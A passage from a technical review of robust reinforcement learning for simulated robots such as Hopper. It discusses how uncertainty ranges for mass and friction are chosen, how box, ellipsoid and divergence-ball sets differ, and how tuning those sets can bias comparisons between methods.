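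SIRSA's lead over Set-EPOpt on HalfCheetah is 340 ± 250, so it may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues ran the risk-sensitive methods at four levels of caution and reported the best. On HalfCheetah, SIRSA did best at the level where it optimises the plain average over the set, so its lead is also weak evidence for caution. The evidence from peg insertion is better, because SIRSA leads Set-EPOpt by about 2.2 standard errors and its best level counted only the worse half of the sampled robots.

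Xie and colleagues also tested the policies with incorrect uncertainty sets, where the true constants were between 1.25 and 2 times the stated width from the centre. SIRSA and plain system identification lost return more slowly than the methods that couldn't update the set, which is useful when the range is only a guess.

Whether a policy can narrow the uncertainty set depends on which parameter is uncertain. In a simple navigation task, the agent could work out its speed from a single step but could learn an obstacle's size only by hitting it. Identifying the parameter worked better for speed, while acting cautiously worked better for obstacle size. Hopper's torso mass is probably more like speed, because it affects every push-off. Friction is more like obstacle size, because while a foot grips, its motion reveals little about how close it is to slipping.

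### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and trains only on the unmodified robot. Its starting point is MBPO, a method that learns a policy together with a model of the robot. The networks then stay frozen, and a planner makes the policy more cautious while it runs:

1. The planner tries out action sequences close to those of the trained policy.
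2. The learned model predicts the next state for each action.
3. An adversary shifts each predicted state, within a small radius, towards states with a lower estimated value.
4. The prediction stops early if several copies of the model disagree too much.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and the planner starts again.

On Hopper, the planner looks up to 40 steps ahead. Over five seeds, it lost less return than plain MBPO when the torso mass, the friction or both changed. Planning without the adversary often gave no extra robustness, but on Reacher, a simple robot arm, such planning accounted for a good part of the gain. Step 4 was also essential on Reacher, because the planner did worse than the original policy when that step was left out.

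Plain MBPO is a fair baseline in terms of access, since both versions have the same training, but the planner uses far more computation when it acts. Each Hopper action took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on the graphics cards tested, and the robot needs a new action every 0.008 seconds, so the method is 11 to 19 times too slow for real time.

Tuning can also leak information about the test. The researchers raised the radius until performance on the nominal robot collapsed, adjusted the disagreement threshold, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. They presumably had to measure performance on changed robots to know when to stop. A stricter protocol would tune on one constant, such as joint damping, and test on others.

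### Where a range can come from

A range is easiest to defend when it describes robots that someone might actually have. Recent robotics papers choose their ranges using several kinds of evidence, and many of the ranges are based on more than one kind.

System identification finds the centre of a range. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) drives each joint of a robot arm and hand with wave-like commands, records the motion, and replays the commands in simulation. It then adjusts each simulated joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated motion matches the recorded one. Training then varies the constants around their nominal values, with wider ranges for the objects the hand holds.

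Identifying a parameter's value doesn't automatically tell you how wide its range should be. *GOTT* (2026) also identifies its stiffness and damping settings on real hardware, then multiplies them by factors of 0.5 to 2.0 and 0.3 to 3.0. A careful fit should have a much smaller error than these ranges cover, so they probably allow for whatever the fit leaves out. Repeating the fit on different days and on several copies of the robot would give a measured width.

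Manufacturing tolerances and planned use can set the limits of a range directly. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) trains with objects of 0.4 to 1.2 kg, scales their inertia with their mass, and varies the robot's friction by only ±25%. *ODYSSEY* (2025) trains a four-legged robot with friction from 0.4 to 2.0 and varies the mass of its body by up to ±5 units (presumably kilograms). It also adds mass to the end of the arm to represent payloads. A one-sided range makes sense there because a payload can only add mass.

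Some ranges seem to follow convention. *Pro-HOI* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) use the same ranges for friction, centre of mass and pushes. Static friction (for a foot at rest) runs from 0.3 to 1.6, and dynamic friction (for a sliding foot) from 0.3 to 1.2. If the code draws the two independently and doesn't correct them, dynamic friction exceeds static friction in about 35% of draws. On real surfaces, friction normally drops once sliding starts.

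A range can also reflect what the algorithm is able to learn. For *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), an earlier setup gave the gripper pads a friction of 100, which let the robot hold objects in physically implausible ways. Policies trained from scratch at low friction learned nothing, so the researchers trained at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 to find the lowest value that still worked. They settled on 2, which is a sensible engineering compromise but was not measured from the pads.

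None of this guarantees that the real robot lies inside the range, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out.

With enough robots to measure, a simple rule gives the coverage. If *n* robots and the next one come from the same production process, the chance that the next one falls between the lowest and highest measured values is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

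If a constant is measured on ten robots, the range from the lowest to the highest value has an 82% chance of containing the value for another robot from the same population. Raising that chance to 95% takes 39 robots. These figures apply to one constant at a time. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Robust Optimization using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, learn the whole set from past data, with a probabilistic guarantee for the resulting decisions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) compares learning a separate interval for every transition probability with estimating the underlying parameters that the transitions share. Estimating the shared parameters gave tighter sets and stronger performance guarantees, in several cases by orders of magnitude. For a robot, this favours modelling uncertainty in the torso mass over modelling it separately for every movement,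 since each movement provides evidence about the same mass.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and divergence balls

A box is easy to read, but using one means treating its corners, where every constant is extreme, as just as plausible as the rest. Suppose each interval extends two standard deviations either side of the nominal value and the errors are independent. A corner is then 2.8 standard deviations from the centre with two constants and 6.6 with 11. Almost no real robot would be at a corner in the second case.

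An ellipsoid cuts off the corners and can include correlations:

$$(\omega-\omega_0)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\omega-\omega_0)\le c$$

Here Σ contains the variances of the constants and the correlations between them, and *c* sets the size. Suppose the torso and thigh masses each have a standard deviation of 5% and a correlation of 0.9, because both parts come from the same batch of material. If the errors are normally distributed, *c* = 6 covers 95% of robots. A robot with both parts 10% heavy has a value of 4.2 and is inside the set. One with a torso 10% heavy and a thigh 10% light has a value of 80 and is far outside. A box would treat the two robots alike. The choice between an ellipsoid and a box matters more as constants are added. If the constants are uncorrelated, an ellipsoid that just touches the sides of its box fills 79% of it with two constants, 52% with three and 0.1% with 11.

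Much of the theory instead uses a ball around the nominal transition rule. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, the ball for each state and action contains every rule within a chosen distance ρ:

$$D\big(P_{s,a},\,P^{0}_{s,a}\big)\le\rho$$

The distance *D* can be the total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared divergence, or the Wasserstein distance. The radius is a design choice, and none of these distances converts directly to kilograms.

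Total variation is a particularly poor fit for MuJoCo, because MuJoCo's steps are deterministic. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary put the robot on its back with a 10% chance at every step, but it excludes a torso that is 1% heavier. The heavier torso slightly changes the next state every time, so the total variation between the two models is 1. Kullback-Leibler balls exclude the heavier torso too, because the divergence is infinite. These distances work better in tasks that are already random, such as the betting game and the slippery-ice game in the planning paper's tests.

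Wasserstein balls can include the heavier torso, because they measure how far the next state moves. But the same mass error moves the next state by different amounts depending on the current state. If Hopper's torso were a free object under a net force of 100 newtons, making it 20% heavier than nominal would change its speed after one step by 0.04 m/s, which is inside the radius of 0.06 that the post-hoc planner uses on Hopper. Under 300 newtons, the difference would be 0.11 m/s, which is outside that radius. Hopper's state also combines distances, angles and speeds, so the same radius allows a different physical change in each.

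Abdullah and colleagues offer a way back to physical units. They approximate their Wasserstein limit by an ellipsoid in the simulator's constants φ:

$$\tfrac12\,(\phi-\phi_0)^\top H_0\,(\phi-\phi_0)\le\varepsilon$$

The matrix H₀ measures how sensitive the robot's motion is to each constant. If a paper published H₀ along with ε, a reader could work out how far each constant may move from its nominal value. With one constant, the limit is √(2ε/H₀) either side of nominal. However, Abdullah and colleagues estimate H₀ from random actions. A Hopper that takes random actions soon falls over, so the estimate may be a poor measure of how much friction matters to one that is hopping well.

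### An example for Hopper

Suppose a laboratory wants to test robustness to changes in Hopper's torso mass and friction. It expects that spare parts and small payloads could change the mass by a factor of up to 1.25 in either direction. Dust or water could halve the friction, and a new rubber sole could raise it by a quarter.

| Constant | Nominal | Training range | Wider test range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
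| Torso mass | 3.53 kg | 2.82–4.41 kg | 2.35–5.30 kg |
| Friction between foot and floor | 2.0 | 1.0–2.5 | 0.7–3.0 |

Both ranges include the nominal robot, unlike the Hopper 2 and 3 sets. The friction range is lopsided for a stated reason. The code has to set the friction of both the foot and the floor, or values below 2.0 will have no effect. It should also scale the torso's inertia with its mass, at least if the spare parts differ in material.

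For testing, the laboratory could use masses of 2.82, 3.16, 3.53, 3.95 and 4.41 kg and frictions of 1.0, 1.25, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. Each list rises in roughly equal percentage steps, and the 25 combinations include the unmodified robot.

Next, the laboratory should train an ordinary TD3 policy on each of the four corner robots alone, to check that every corner is solvable. With three seeds of 2 million steps per corner, this takes 24 million steps, about as many as five M2TD3 runs. The laboratory needs to set a passing score beforehand. A threshold of 1,000 points would be too low, because a Hopper can score that by standing still. To score 2,000, a robot that stays up for the whole episode has to average about 1 metre per second. A faster robot can reach 2,000 and then fall, so the laboratory should also record episode lengths.

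If every specialist fails at the light, slippery corner of the range, the cause could still be poor training. A reasonable second attempt would be to continue training a policy that already hops on the normal robot, or to try another algorithm. If that also fails, the laboratory can use an elliptical range that excludes the corner and report the exclusion, or keep the corner and score by regret.

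The set should also be hard enough to require robust training. The laboratory can check this by training TD3 on the nominal robot with ten seeds and testing it on all 25 combinations. On Small Hopper 1, TD3's worst-case score was close to its return on the unmodified robot, so a robust method could improve little on it. If TD3 does equally well here, the expected changes in mass and friction don't require robust training, and the laboratory should publish that useful finding before moving on to other constants.

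Adding the ends of the wider ranges to the grid gives 49 combinations, 24 of them outside the training box. The laboratory should not test on those 24 until all the settings are final, and should report their results separately. No method has trained on these robots, so the results show how each method performs when the training range was too narrow. DR and M2TD3 will still have an advantage over TD3 because they trained on robots closer to these 24.

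### Does this favour the new method?

Adjusting an uncertainty set until the baselines fail can unfairly favour the new method if the researcher looks at its scores, or those of its robust rivals, while adjusting. Suppose two methods are equally good and the researcher tries ten unrelated ranges. The chance that the new method looks significantly better on at least one of them, at the usual 5% level, is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Real candidate ranges overlap, which lowers this figure, but they can also favour one method systematically. DR clearly beats M2TD3 on the narrow HalfCheetah friction range but only ties with it on the wide one, so testing only on the wide range would hide DR's lead.

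The Hopper procedure avoids most of this problem because it bases the limits on plausible errors and checks them only with plain TD3. The researcher should run the new method and its rivals only after the range is final, and should publish every range they tried, including those on which TD3 did well. Borrowing the constants from an earlier paper, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* does, also helps prevent cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the range is realistic.

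Some bias remains. If a researcher keeps a set only because TD3 fails on it, that choice partly explains a large lead over TD3, so the lead is weak evidence about the new method. A fair comparison uses methods that had the same access to the set during training and whose results did not influence the choice of range. For a method that trains on the whole set, this means including at least DR.
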